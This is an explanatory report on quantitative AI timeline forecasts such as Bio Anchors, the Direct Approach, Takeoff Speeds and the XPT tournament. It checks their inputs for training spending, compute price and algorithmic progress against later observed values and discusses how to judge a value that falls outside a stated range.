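# When AI Forecasting Inputs Fall Outside Their Stated Ranges

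## How AI forecasting models use ranges, and when a value falls outside one

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability and how fast the resources behind it will grow along the way. Some survey researchers and ask for a year. Some extend the trend in past test scores. Others build quantitative models. They start with things people can count or estimate, such as developers' spending on computing or the price of a chip, and use them to project a date.

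The inputs to a model of this last sort aren't known exactly, so the modeler gives some of them a range and a probability, such as 90%, that the true value falls within it. The best-known models date from 2020 to 2023, so many of their inputs can already be compared with what happened, and some of the observed values lie well outside the stated ranges. How much such a miss counts against a forecast depends on how the model used the input and what kind of range the forecaster gave.

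### From inputs to a date

Most of these models are based on training computation, the amount of calculation done in the training run, when an AI system adjusts itself to a large number of examples. *Grokking bioanchors*, an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI, gives reasons for basing forecasts on this quantity. Many techniques that now work well are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. Unlike data and algorithms, computation also has a standard unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

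More dollars buy more FLOP, cheaper hardware buys more FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplies the three together:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

The last two terms give the physical computation, and the first converts it into the FLOP of a base year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten with 2020 software. Because the three terms multiply, a modeler can forecast their growth rates separately and add them.

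To forecast a date, the modeler also needs the requirement, which is the amount of effective compute that would be enough to train the system in question. For most of these models, that system is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's retrospective from 2026, explains that the rest is simple division once the modeler has a requirement and a growth rate.

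In an invented example, the largest run today uses 10^24 FLOP and the requirement is 10^34, a gap of ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Spending doubles every year, which adds 0.30 orders of magnitude a year. The price of a FLOP halves every two and a half years, which adds 0.12. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a fixed result every two years, which adds 0.15. The total is 0.57 a year, so the gap closes in about seventeen and a half years. If algorithms instead halved the computation needed every eight months, the total would be 0.87 and the gap would close in about eleven and a half years. An error in the starting point has a much smaller effect. If today's largest run were ten times bigger than the modeler believed, the date would move by less than two years.

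This skeleton is still in use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets the effective compute required for an "automated coder" from measurements of how long a software task AI systems can complete. (An automated coder, in the group's definition, is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.)

### Four sources of inputs

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), known as Bio Anchors, estimates the year in which some project could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as an existing example of general intelligence and estimated the computation behind it in six ways. The lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, for which her median is about 10^28 FLOP. The highest is all the computation nervous systems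 have performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. She put 90% of her probability on the six anchors combined and 10% on all of them being too low, which produced a very wide distribution. Her affordability assumptions were much narrower. According to Epoch AI's explainer, she assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, and spending doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest economy. The median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

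Bio Anchors contains ranges, but not for the quantities that anyone can check today. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected to this in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, where he called the halving times for price and for algorithms "static point estimates" and said they should be distributions that change over time. Cotra did give alternatives for some inputs, such as a conservative estimate of $300 million alongside her $1 billion estimate for the most expensive training run of 2025, but she attached no probability to the space between them. Where actual values departed from these trends, they departed from a point estimate or from the outermost of a few scenarios, not from a range with a stated probability. Such a departure still matters to the forecast date, but it doesn't show whether Cotra's stated uncertainty was too small, because she stated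 hardly any for these inputs.

The model's purpose also matters. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Bio Anchors while granting most of the criticisms. He writes that the model treats computing power as the only major obstacle and leaves out factors almost certain to be significant, so its use is to rule out some extreme views about dates. A reader who accepts that will be less troubled if the output is off by a few years, but a growth rate that is wrong by a large factor also moves the bounds.

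Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* describes the Direct Approach, which Epoch AI released in 2023. It uses the same division into spending, price and algorithms, but takes the requirement from a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that relates a language model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it trained on. The better a model predicts human text, the more of its output a judge must read to tell it from an expert's. Epoch AI estimates how much computation would keep the two indistinguishable over roughly the length of a scientific paper, and its 80% range for the number of tokens (word fragments) a judge would have to read is 2,000 to 222,000. Nearly every other input also has a probability distribution with an 80% range. Each of many simulation runs draws one value from every distribution and, year by year, multiplies algorithmic progress, investment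 and FLOP per dollar. Transformative AI arrives when the product exceeds that run's requirement, and the probability for a given year is the share of runs that have crossed by then. Some of the ranges come from trends fitted to historical data and others from polls of Epoch AI's own staff. The staff add that the output illustrates extrapolation and is not their considered view of the date.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published the Takeoff Speeds model in June 2023. He kept Cotra's distribution for the requirement but replaced her fixed trends with an economic model in which research spending improves chips and algorithms, and AI that can already do part of the research speeds up the rest. Several of his inputs therefore can't be looked up. One is how much more effective compute it takes to get from AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.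 Davidson guesses a factor of 10,000 and finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. Astral Codex Ten's lay account of the model lists sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones, each with a distribution of possible values. Sampling from them gives a median of 2043 for AGI, which Davidson defines as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

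Davidson deliberately chose a slow value for at least one input. Most measurements he knew of had algorithmic efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Bio Anchors in conservatively assuming 2.5 years, and noted that a more aggressive choice would bring AGI forward by two to five years. When an input is deliberately conservative, a faster value is less surprising to its author than it would be if the input were a best guess.

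The fourth source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together 89 experts on existential risk and 80 "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. They argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. Among dozens of questions, they forecast the cost of the largest AI experiment, the lowest price of computing power and the efficiency of training on a standard image-recognition test. They gave forecasts for the end of 2024 and 2030, and for two of the three quantities, 2050 as well. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, later replaced the modelers' own inputs with these forecasts. Her *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* does this for Cotra's model, using the forecasts of the 31 or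 32 superforecasters who answered each of the key questions.

For the Direct Approach, the companion post *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's input ranges with the superforecasters'. Epoch AI's 80% range for algorithmic progress was then 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, and the superforecasters' 90% range was 0.09 to 0.20. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one of them had to miss the true rate. The ranges for yearly growth in spending do not overlap either, at 34% to 91% for Epoch AI and 6.4% to 11% for the superforecasters. When Hadshar swapped the numbers, growth in spending moved the model's date the most and the level of current spending hardly mattered, as the arithmetic of the invented case would suggest.

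### What counts as a miss

Here, a miss is an observed value outside the stated range. Misses vary widely in size, and a logarithmic scale is the natural way to measure that size because these quantities grow by multiplication.

Suppose a forecast has a median of 20 and a 90% range of 10 to 40, and the forecaster thinks the value is about equally likely to be half the median or double it. The range is lopsided on an ordinary scale but symmetrical on a logarithmic one, and a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve) fits it exactly. In a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation here is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 1.645, or 0.42. If the observed value is 80, it is four times the median. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, which puts the value 1.39 / 0.42 = 3.3 standard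 deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. The forecaster had given about one chance in 2,000 to a value that high or higher.

An observed value of 45 would also be a miss. It lies 1.9 standard deviations out, and the forecaster had given about one chance in 37 to a value at least that high. A table that marks both 45 and 80 only as "outside the range" leaves out how unlikely the forecaster thought each value was. If 10 to 40 had been an 80% range, the forecaster would have been expressing more uncertainty, and 80 would be 2.6 standard deviations out, with about one chance in 190 of a value at least that high. Epoch AI states 80% ranges and the XPT comparison uses 90% ranges, so their misses need to be converted to standard deviations or probabilities before they can be compared.

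Whether a value outside a range is surprising depends on what the range describes. A range for an outcome shows where the next value may fall, whereas a range for an average shows only how precisely a median or fitted trend is known. The second kind narrows as data accumulate, even if outcomes remain just as unpredictable. Suppose 32 forecasters each give a best guess, and 90% of the guesses lie between 10 and 40 around a median of 20. By the usual formula for the error of a median, the 90% range for the group's median is only about 17 to 23. An observed value of 30 would fall outside that range but well within the spread of individual guesses.

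This confusion arose over the XPT almost at once. Under the institute's announcement, a reader remarked that the intervals around the extinction forecasts looked very narrow. Another replied that they were intervals for the median forecast in each group and left out each forecaster's own uncertainty. The same question applies to the AI inputs, because Hadshar describes their ranges in two ways. Her post on Bio Anchors says that the most aggressive and most conservative superforecaster values can be treated as a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. Her post on the Direct Approach says that forecasters gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and that the range runs from the median of the 5th percentiles to the median of the 95th. That is much closer to a range for the outcome, since it reflects how unsure a typical forecaster was. If she built both sets of ranges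 in the second way, the Bio Anchors label understates how much uncertainty they cover, and a value outside them should count more heavily against the forecasts than the label implies.

Even the second construction has a problem when the quantity is a growth rate. No one in the tournament gave a range for yearly growth, so Hadshar inferred it from the forecasts for two dates. The natural way to do that is to pair the low forecast for 2024 with the low one for 2030, and the high with the high. If a forecaster thought a low value in 2024 might be followed by a high one in 2030, their range of growth rates was wider than this method gives. The XPT growth ranges are therefore probably too narrow, but the percentiles alone aren't enough to work out by how much.

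Fitted trends raise the same problem. Hadshar quotes Cottier's estimate that the cost of training runs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year from 2009 to 2022, with a 90% range of 0.37 to 0.56, or 134% to 263% a year. Epoch AI drew on Cottier's 2023 analysis for its spending input, and its present 80% range for future spending growth, 146% to 246% a year, is just inside Cottier's. Epoch AI's range looks very much like the uncertainty about the slope of the historical trend, carried forward. If so, one year of unusually fast or slow growth is no evidence against it, because the range describes a rate that each simulated future holds until spending nears a ceiling. Several years at a different rate would be evidence against it, but the range does not cover the possibility that the trend itself bends before the ceiling.

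Epoch AI has also changed its ranges, so anyone testing a value against them has to name the version. The fair choice is the version in place before the observation came in. Until October 2023, its range for annual spending growth was the 34% to 91% in Hadshar's comparison, which followed the trend for the very largest training runs. The newer range, 146% to 246%, follows the trend for all significant runs in its data. Spending that doubles every year grows by 100%, which is above the old range and below the new one. Epoch AI has used three ranges for algorithmic progress, in orders of magnitude a year: 0.35 to 0.75 from a staff poll, then 0.21 to 0.65, then 0.244 to 0.775. The appendix that specifies the simulation still lists the first, along with the older range for spending.

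The observed value is also uncertain, because it is usually an estimate. For the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, Hadshar's post on the Direct Approach contains both $43 million and $50 million. When she compares the forecasts with what had happened by 2023, she rightly makes her conclusion conditional on accepting Epoch AI's estimates. In the invented example, suppose the observation of 80 is itself uncertain by a factor of two either way, again at 90%. Combining the two uncertainties as the square root of the sum of their squares raises the standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.60 and reduces the miss from 3.3 standard deviations to 2.3. That is still a fairly large miss, but a value of 45 with the same uncertainty would no longer be worth mentioning.

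A forecast and the observation it is compared with often concern slightly different quantities. Hadshar notes that none of the XPT questions exactly matches an input to Cotra's model. The tournament asked for a chip's retail price at release, whereas Cotra allowed for large companies paying two to three times less. On algorithms, the tournament asked about one image-recognition test, while Cotra's input is the computation needed to train a transformative system, which she expected to fall more slowly. The dates also differ, with one using 2024 and the other 2025. Some of these differences are large enough to move a value from outside a range to inside it. Hadshar estimates that the discount for large buyers would explain most of the difference between the two price forecasts.

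Some misses are expected even when ranges are well calibrated. If a forecaster gives ten independent, well-calibrated 90% ranges, one should fail on average. There is a 65% chance that at least one fails and about a 7% chance that three or more do. If Davidson had given a 90% range for each of his sixty-six parameters, good calibration would mean about six or seven misses. A list of inputs that left their ranges therefore shows little about calibration unless we also know how many stayed inside.

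The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but in AI they are not. An investment boom raises spending on training runs and also pays for the research that improves chips and algorithms. Davidson's model includes this link. An unexpected change in investor enthusiasm can therefore push several inputs above their ranges, or several below, in the same year. Three such misses are stronger evidence of overconfidence than one, but much less than three times as strong.

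### Why early misses show first

When a forecast gives a range of dates, early misses show up before late ones. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave a 90% range of 2030 to 2060 for the arrival of some kind of AI. If it arrives in 2027, everyone can see the miss that year, but if it arrives in 2070, nobody can know the forecast missed until 2060 has passed. Anyone who counts misses before then will find only early ones.

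The effect can occur even when forecasters are unbiased. If a hundred separate milestones all have that same range, and the ranges are well made, about five milestones will arrive before 2030 and about five after 2060. Early arrivals are evidence that forecasters are too cautious only if they exceed the 5% that the forecasters themselves expected before 2030. Someone who counts the misses in 2031 will find only early arrivals, though, and may well conclude that forecasters are too cautious without making that comparison.

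The Takeoff Speeds model gives a lopsided range for when AGI will arrive. In the published table of its simulated results, *Monte Carlo analysis*, a tenth of the runs reach AGI by 2029, half by 2043, and the 90th percentile is 2100 or later. The only way AGI could arrive this century and fall outside that 80% range is by arriving before 2029.

Something similar happens with forecasts of records, such as the XPT's question about how much the largest AI experiment *by the end of* 2024 would cost. The highest cost so far can only go up, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong years before the deadline, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. For a lowest price, it is the forecast that is too high that can be proved wrong early. In her 2023 comparison, Hadshar could already call the superforecasters' figure for 2024 inaccurate, but she could not yet judge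 Cotra's $1 billion for 2025, which was far above any cost on record. Once the deadline has passed, errors in both directions can be checked, which is a good reason to give most weight to inputs forecast for a fixed year that is now over.

Evidence that AGI will arrive late builds up gradually before a range ends, because each year without AGI makes later dates somewhat more likely. When Epoch AI set the compute requirement in the Direct Approach, it moved probability away from the lowest values because training runs had reached about 10^25 FLOP without producing transformative AI. Davidson's distribution would need the same adjustment if 2029 ended without AGI, since that would rule out about a tenth of his simulated futures. A count of misses will include early arrivals but not the years that pass without AGI.

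## Spending on the largest training runs

The models use two spending inputs, which are the cost of the largest training run at the start of the forecast and how fast that cost grows afterwards. The XPT superforecasters' starting figure was far too low, and Cotra's appears to have been too high. The early growth figures were all too low, though by how much depends on the years measured. Cost here means the computing for the final run that produced a model, without salaries, failed attempts or smaller experiments.

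### Forecasts of the level

The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a 5th percentile of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million. For 2030, the superforecasters' median was about $100 million and their 95th percentile was about $250 million.

Cotra had expected a much steeper rise. Hadshar quotes her as thinking it "quite likely" that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Her main forecast for 2025 was a $1 billion run. That required spending to double about every six months, which she thought matched the recent pace and what a company like Google could afford. Her estimates included unpublished runs. She guessed that the largest of these already used two to eight times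 the computation of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, and cost $2 million to $8 million. In 2022 she slightly lowered her odds of a billion-dollar run by 2025 because a market downturn had hit technology companies hard.

The third forecast is Ben Cottier's, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). He took 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 and estimated what each cost to train by dividing its training computation by the number of FLOP a dollar bought at the time. He assumed that developers run chips at 35% of peak speed and replace them after two years. By this method, the most expensive system, at $3.27 million, was Minerva, a language model for mathematics that Google published in June 2022. Extending the overall trend from Minerva gives about $60 million at the start of 2025. Cottier's forecast for 2025 was much higher,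 at $380 million, with a 90% range of $55 million to $1.5 billion. He had corrected for biases he saw in the cost estimates, and he warned that the corrections were partly based on intuition.

### What the runs cost

Epoch AI's two cost figures for GPT-4, $43 million and $50 million, are for a training run in 2022, probably in August. If that date is right, OpenAI had already spent more than the superforecasters' median for 2024 two months before they settled on it, as Hadshar points out. But GPT-4's cost was still within their range. Their 95th percentile is twice their median, so the standard deviation above the median is 0.42 on the logarithmic scale, as in the earlier invented example. On that scale, $50 million is only 0.8 standard deviations above the median.

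The choice of price can change whether GPT-4 falls within the range. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Epoch AI, 2024) also estimates costs at cloud rental prices, which include the vendor's profit. The resulting figures are about twice as high. Doubling the two estimates puts GPT-4 at $86 million to $100 million, which is 2.1 to 2.5 standard deviations above the median and outside the range. Salaries would add more. For the models in the study, computing hardware made up 47% to 65% of the full development cost and energy 2% to 6%. Most of the rest went to research staff.

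The choice of price no longer matters with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the model's final training run cost about $400 million. The tournament's deadline was the end of 2024, but companies pay for computing before they release a model, so Epoch AI matches a company's spending to the models it releases one quarter later. By that rule, OpenAI paid for GPT-4.5's computing in 2024.

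| Forecaster | Made in | For | Central figure | Stated range | Against $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | end of 2024 | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million (90%) | 11 times too low |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion | none; $300 million as a conservative case | 2.5 times too high |
| Cottier | January 2023 | 2025 | $380 million | $55 million to $1.5 billion (90%) | about right |

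On the logarithmic scale, $400 million is 5.8 standard deviations above the superforecasters' median. A bell curve fitted to their forecast gives a cost that high less than one chance in 100 million. That probability deserves little trust, because the forecasters stated nothing beyond their 95th percentile. Cottier also warns that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller than his estimates. If the 90% interval around the GPT-4.5 figure extends a factor of three either way, the miss falls to 3.1 standard deviations, which is still large and has about one chance in 1,000.

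The forecast for 2030 also already looks too low. Its median is $100 million and its 95th percentile is $250 million, which puts $400 million 2.5 standard deviations above the median. A cost at least that high has about one chance in 150, or about one in 18 after allowing for the same factor of three in the estimate. But the forecast covers the costliest run by the end of 2030, and developers still have years to spend more.

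Cotra's forecast, by contrast, appears to have been too high. She expected a run of at least $80 million by the end of 2021, but the most expensive published system in Cottier's data by then was Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, at $2 million to $3 million depending on the method. Even a secret run eight times as expensive would have cost only $24 million. Her 2020 figure of $20 million is easier to defend. One XPT team estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, cost $4.6 million, and eight times that is $37 million. But Cottier's hardware-only estimate for GPT-3 is at most $1.1 million, and eight times that is only about $9 million.

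The gap is smaller for 2025. GPT-4.5 had an estimated cost above Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million but less than half of her $1 billion figure. Her figures are in 2020 dollars, so adjusting for inflation widens the gap slightly. However, the uncertainty range for GPT-4.5's cost extends above $1 billion, and her forecast covered all completed runs, including unpublished ones. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that her $1 billion figure was too high.

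One crowd forecast did contain the result. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, users of the public forecasting site predict the figure for each year, and the earliest year resolved at $178 million. That is about four times the estimate for GPT-4 and less than half the estimate for GPT-4.5. The community's median was $128 million, and the result fell within the middle half of its distribution, which ran from $60 million to $214 million. A single hit in a 50% range proves little, since half of all results should land there. The range was also wide. Extended to 90% on a logarithmic scale, it would span a factor of about 22, compared with seven for the superforecasters' range. The Metaculus users also had an easier task, because they could keep revising their forecasts as new cost estimates came out.

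### Growth

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* gives forecast growth in spending of 6.4% to 11% a year for the superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for the experts. Hadshar inferred both ranges from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050. At the superforecasters' median pace, spending doubles every 8.4 years and grows from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million by 2050, which is less than the estimated cost of GPT-4.5.

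The superforecasters expected most of the growth early, which a 26-year average doesn't show. Going from $35 million in 2024 to $100 million in 2030 takes growth of 19% a year, and the next twenty years need less than 6%. Applying the 11% to the 95th percentile of $70 million gives about $130 million for 2030, roughly half the superforecasters' own 95th percentile for that year. A fairer reading of their forecast for the 2020s is therefore about 20% a year, which is still well below the bottom of the Direct Approach's first range, 34% to 91.4% (80%).

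Epoch AI took that first range from Cottier's study, but his headline rate of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling, is much higher than the 0.13 to 0.28 implied by the Direct Approach range. Epoch AI most likely used Cottier's forecast instead of his historical trend. He expected growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year after 2025, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.3. Assuming a normal distribution, the 80% range is 0.12 to 0.28, or 32% to 90% a year, which almost exactly matches the Direct Approach range.

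Cottier based the lower rate partly on a separate trend for 25 "large-scale" systems, which used unusually large amounts of computation for their time. Their cost had grown by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year since late 2015, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.4. He also doubted that the headline rate could last. If costs kept growing at that rate from Minerva, a single run would cost more than $233 billion, or 1% of 2021 US output, by 2032. With his preferred figures, that would happen in 2040.

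Cottier described a weakness in the large-scale trend. Its early points include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing programs, which cost far more than anything else at the time. AlphaGo Zero, at an estimated $1.5 million in 2017, was 3.7 orders of magnitude above the general trend line, and its record stood for about four years. A trend line that starts this high will look flat. Cottier also noted that spending on the largest systems could not keep growing so much more slowly than spending on the rest, because the rest would soon overtake them. He still concluded that it was growing more slowly, but treated the problem as a source of extra uncertainty.

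Later measurements gave much higher rates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found growth of 2.6 times a year at cloud prices, with a 95% range of 2.1 to 3.2, and its main method gave a similar result. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reports the rate in its title for the largest models, which equals 2.8 times a year. Epoch AI now gives 3.5 times a year. The Direct Approach's first range went up to 1.9 times a year, and the range that replaced it, 146% to 246% annual growth, is roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times.

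These measurements cover many years before the Direct Approach appeared, so they show mainly that Epoch AI had misjudged the past trend. Testing the range as a forecast requires data on growth since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database and finds that the record cost rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026. Over three and a third years, that is a doubling every year. This rate falls between the two ranges, 1.6 standard deviations above the middle of the first. The correction may have overshot as a forecast of the record since 2023.

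The rates disagree so much because records come in jumps with long gaps between them. From AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to Minerva in 2022, the record grew by about 18% a year. From GPT-3 in 2020, at Cottier's $1.1 million, to GPT-4.5, it grew about 3.5-fold a year. The estimated record has risen tenfold since GPT-4, but it seems to have hardly moved for more than a year at the end of that period. Measured growth is therefore low at the end of a gap and high just after a jump. The XPT's participants were writing at the end of the longest gap, and the superforecasters expected growth of 19% a year from 2024 to 2030, almost the same as the rate from AlphaGo Zero to Minerva.

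### The reasons for low forecasts

In their written arguments, some teams did treat the gap as the trend. One team wrote that training costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years, with DeepMind's AlphaZero and Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, both near that figure. The 5th percentile of the forecast for 2024 was also $10 million, which would mean no new record in two years. Another team calculated that the largest run of 2021 would have needed to cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion to match the fast growth of the 2010s, and noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

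According to one team, the main disagreement was between people who applied a modest multiplier to current costs and people who followed Cotra in expecting fast growth up to some anchor, such as the budgets of technology companies or the share of output that governments have spent on megaprojects. The first group was in effect assuming that little would change, and the median reflected their view.

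Several teams expected a shortage of text. Shortly before the tournament, DeepMind had published its work on Chinchilla, a language model that was smaller than its rivals but trained on more text. DeepMind concluded that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of data they used. One team inferred that language models would shrink and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4's training run cost about thirteen times as much as Minerva's.

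Forecasters also pointed to cost cutting at Meta and Google and thought that the period of easy money might be over. Some suspected that researchers had been spending so much to show off. Another argument was that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size and hold costs flat or even reduce them. Chips and algorithms did improve, but developers used the savings to train bigger models and raised their spending as well. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the cost.

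Forecasters also seemed to agree that a training run of more than a few months is unwise, which would limit how much a developer can spend on one. This limit is real, but it had not constrained spending by 2024. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects training time to reach nine months, beyond which runs stop making economic sense, around 2027 (90% range 2025 to 2029). Developers can also spend more without lengthening a run by using more chips at once.

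The tournament's list of reasons for low forecasts also includes the possibility that the most expensive experiments would stay secret, but this was a misreading because the question covered unreleased models too. Cotra had used the same fact to argue for a higher figure. Readers sometimes add reversion to the mean, but the team that made that argument was writing about algorithmic efficiency.

Some forecasters argued for higher figures because they expected companies to spend more as AI began to make money, and rivalry between rich firms, or between the United States and China, to push costs up. But even the higher forecasts were modest. The argument about making money came from a team whose median for 2024 was $25 million, and the team used it to explain why some members had gone above that.

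Discussion moved the experts in the wrong direction. They began with much higher figures than the superforecasters and came down, while the superforecasters moved up slightly. Some critics suggest that this was groupthink, and that people who do well in forecasting tournaments learn to defer to one another. That is possible, but the evidence is weak, because only 14 to 19 experts answered these questions, five to seven of them AI specialists, and honest argument also brings people's views closer together. The persuasive arguments in the autumn of 2022 were mostly for low spending, and they convinced some of the people who had started out nearer the truth.

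The best defence of the superforecasters is that they had to stop forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and before anyone outside the company knew much about GPT-4. The investment boom that followed was hard to foresee in a market downturn, and Cotra was lowering her own forecast at about the same time. Critics reply that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing, and that GPT-3 had since been widely recognized as a success. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for spending in 2030 was half of what Microsoft had invested in computing for OpenAI in 2019.

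The Microsoft deal is weaker evidence than it looks, because $500 million of computing has to cover several years of experiments as well as the final runs. It does show that one company could easily have afforded a run of more than $70 million before 2025. Cottier's forecast is a better guide to what a careful person could have expected. He published it two months after ChatGPT's release but before GPT-4's, using data that ended in August 2022. Extending the trend in that data gave $60 million, which was inside the superforecasters' range, so their median was low but defensible. Their upper limit was not defensible, because Cottier had much the same record of costs and put his upper limit at $1.5 billion.

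### The largest runs in 2026

The most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to published estimates. Poleg's series, in inflation-adjusted 2023 dollars, had not reached $1 billion by July 2026. The series includes only models whose costs Epoch AI can estimate, so it could be missing a more expensive run.

Companies' total spending suggests that a single training run may well cost $1 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Most of that did not go into any single run, since companies also pay to serve customers, and final training runs use only a minority of their research computing. But at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, a run that used one fortieth of the year's computing would cost $1 billion.

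In Cotra's path, spending on the largest training run doubles about every two years from $1 billion in 2025. She reasoned that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project, with perhaps $100 billion going to the final run. If the largest run cost $400 million in 2025 and the cost keeps doubling every year, it will overtake her path between 2027 and 2028. If the cost had grown 3.5 times a year, it would have overtaken her path in 2026, at about $1.4 billion, but no published estimate yet shows a run of that size.

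## The price of computation

Modelers describe the price of computation with two inputs: the number of FLOP a dollar buys in a starting year and the time the price takes to halve. Both main forecasts of the first input were too low. Cotra raised hers almost tenfold in 2022, and the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024 lay below Epoch AI's 2023 figure. Measurements of the halving time so far are more consistent with Cotra's forecast than with the superforecasters'.

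### From a chip to FLOP per dollar

A buyer pays for a chip once and then runs it for years, so the calculation spreads the price over everything the chip computes in its working life:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed × lifetime × utilization ÷ price

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a training run reaches. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a range of 20% to 70% for AI training.

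The H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2023, has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, and Epoch AI puts its price that year at $30,000. Running at that speed for a two-year lifetime, or about 63 million seconds, the chip would perform 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 2.1 exaFLOP per dollar (1 exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP), or 0.7 at one-third utilization. For a rented chip, the calculation uses one hour of computing and the hourly price. It leaves out the chip's lifetime because the vendor covers the cost of wear.

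The number format affects the price of computation even more. Chips calculate faster when each number takes up fewer bits, and the H100 is about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. The speed of 990 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit numbers. At 32 bits, the same chip at the same price yields 0.14 exaFLOP per dollar. Our World in Data (2025) charts the 32-bit speed and warns that modern training typically uses faster, less precise formats.

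| Forecast or estimate | Year it describes | ExaFLOP per dollar | Price and utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | 0.4 | rental price, one-third |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2025 | 3.8 | price for large buyers, about half |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2024 | 0.7 (90% range 0.36 to 1.5) | retail price at release |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 2023 | 4.2 | release price, full speed |
| Epoch AI, latest | end of 2025 | 5.5 | estimated purchase prices, full speed |

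Epoch AI's 2023 figure is for the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX graphics card, the best value it found among chips for AI, at 32 bits and with a two-year lifetime. The latest figure is an average over all the AI chips that companies bought in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI publishes it as 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, a unit that multiplies speed by the number of bits to allow comparison of chips with different formats. Dividing by 16 bits and assuming two years at full speed gives the 5.5 in the table.

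Epoch AI's 2023 value is six times the superforecasters' median and nearly three times their upper limit. By the method used for spending, it lies 3.9 standard deviations above the median, which corresponds to a chance of about one in 20,000. The tournament asked for the lowest price by the end of 2024, so if the two figures measure the same thing, the forecast was already wrong a year before its deadline.

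### Cotra's tenfold correction

Cotra's figure of 0.4 exaFLOP per dollar for 2025 implies 0.1 for 2020, since she assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Hadshar quotes three reasons Cotra gave in 2022 why the 2020 figure had been too low.

Cotra had used the rental price of NVIDIA's V100, about $1 an hour. By her account, the chip came out in 2018 and was becoming outdated by 2020, so her figure better described 2018 or 2019. Its successor, the A100, appeared just after her report and delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar. NVIDIA similarly claims that the A100 is almost three times as fast on one language task, with cloud prices often only modestly higher. Cotra already knew about the A100 in 2020 and cited a technical adviser's opinion of it as a reason to expect prices to fall faster, but she kept the V100 as her starting point.

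The rental price was also the wrong price for her purpose. Her model estimates what the best-funded developer could afford, and large companies pay for computing at a half to a third of the price that the V100's rental price implied. This was already true in 2020. Epoch AI's cost estimates for training runs also suggest a large gap, since they roughly double at cloud prices.

Only the third correction reflects a change in the world. Cotra had assumed that training runs reach a third of peak speed, which matched practice at the time. By 2022 she thought the fraction had risen to about half.

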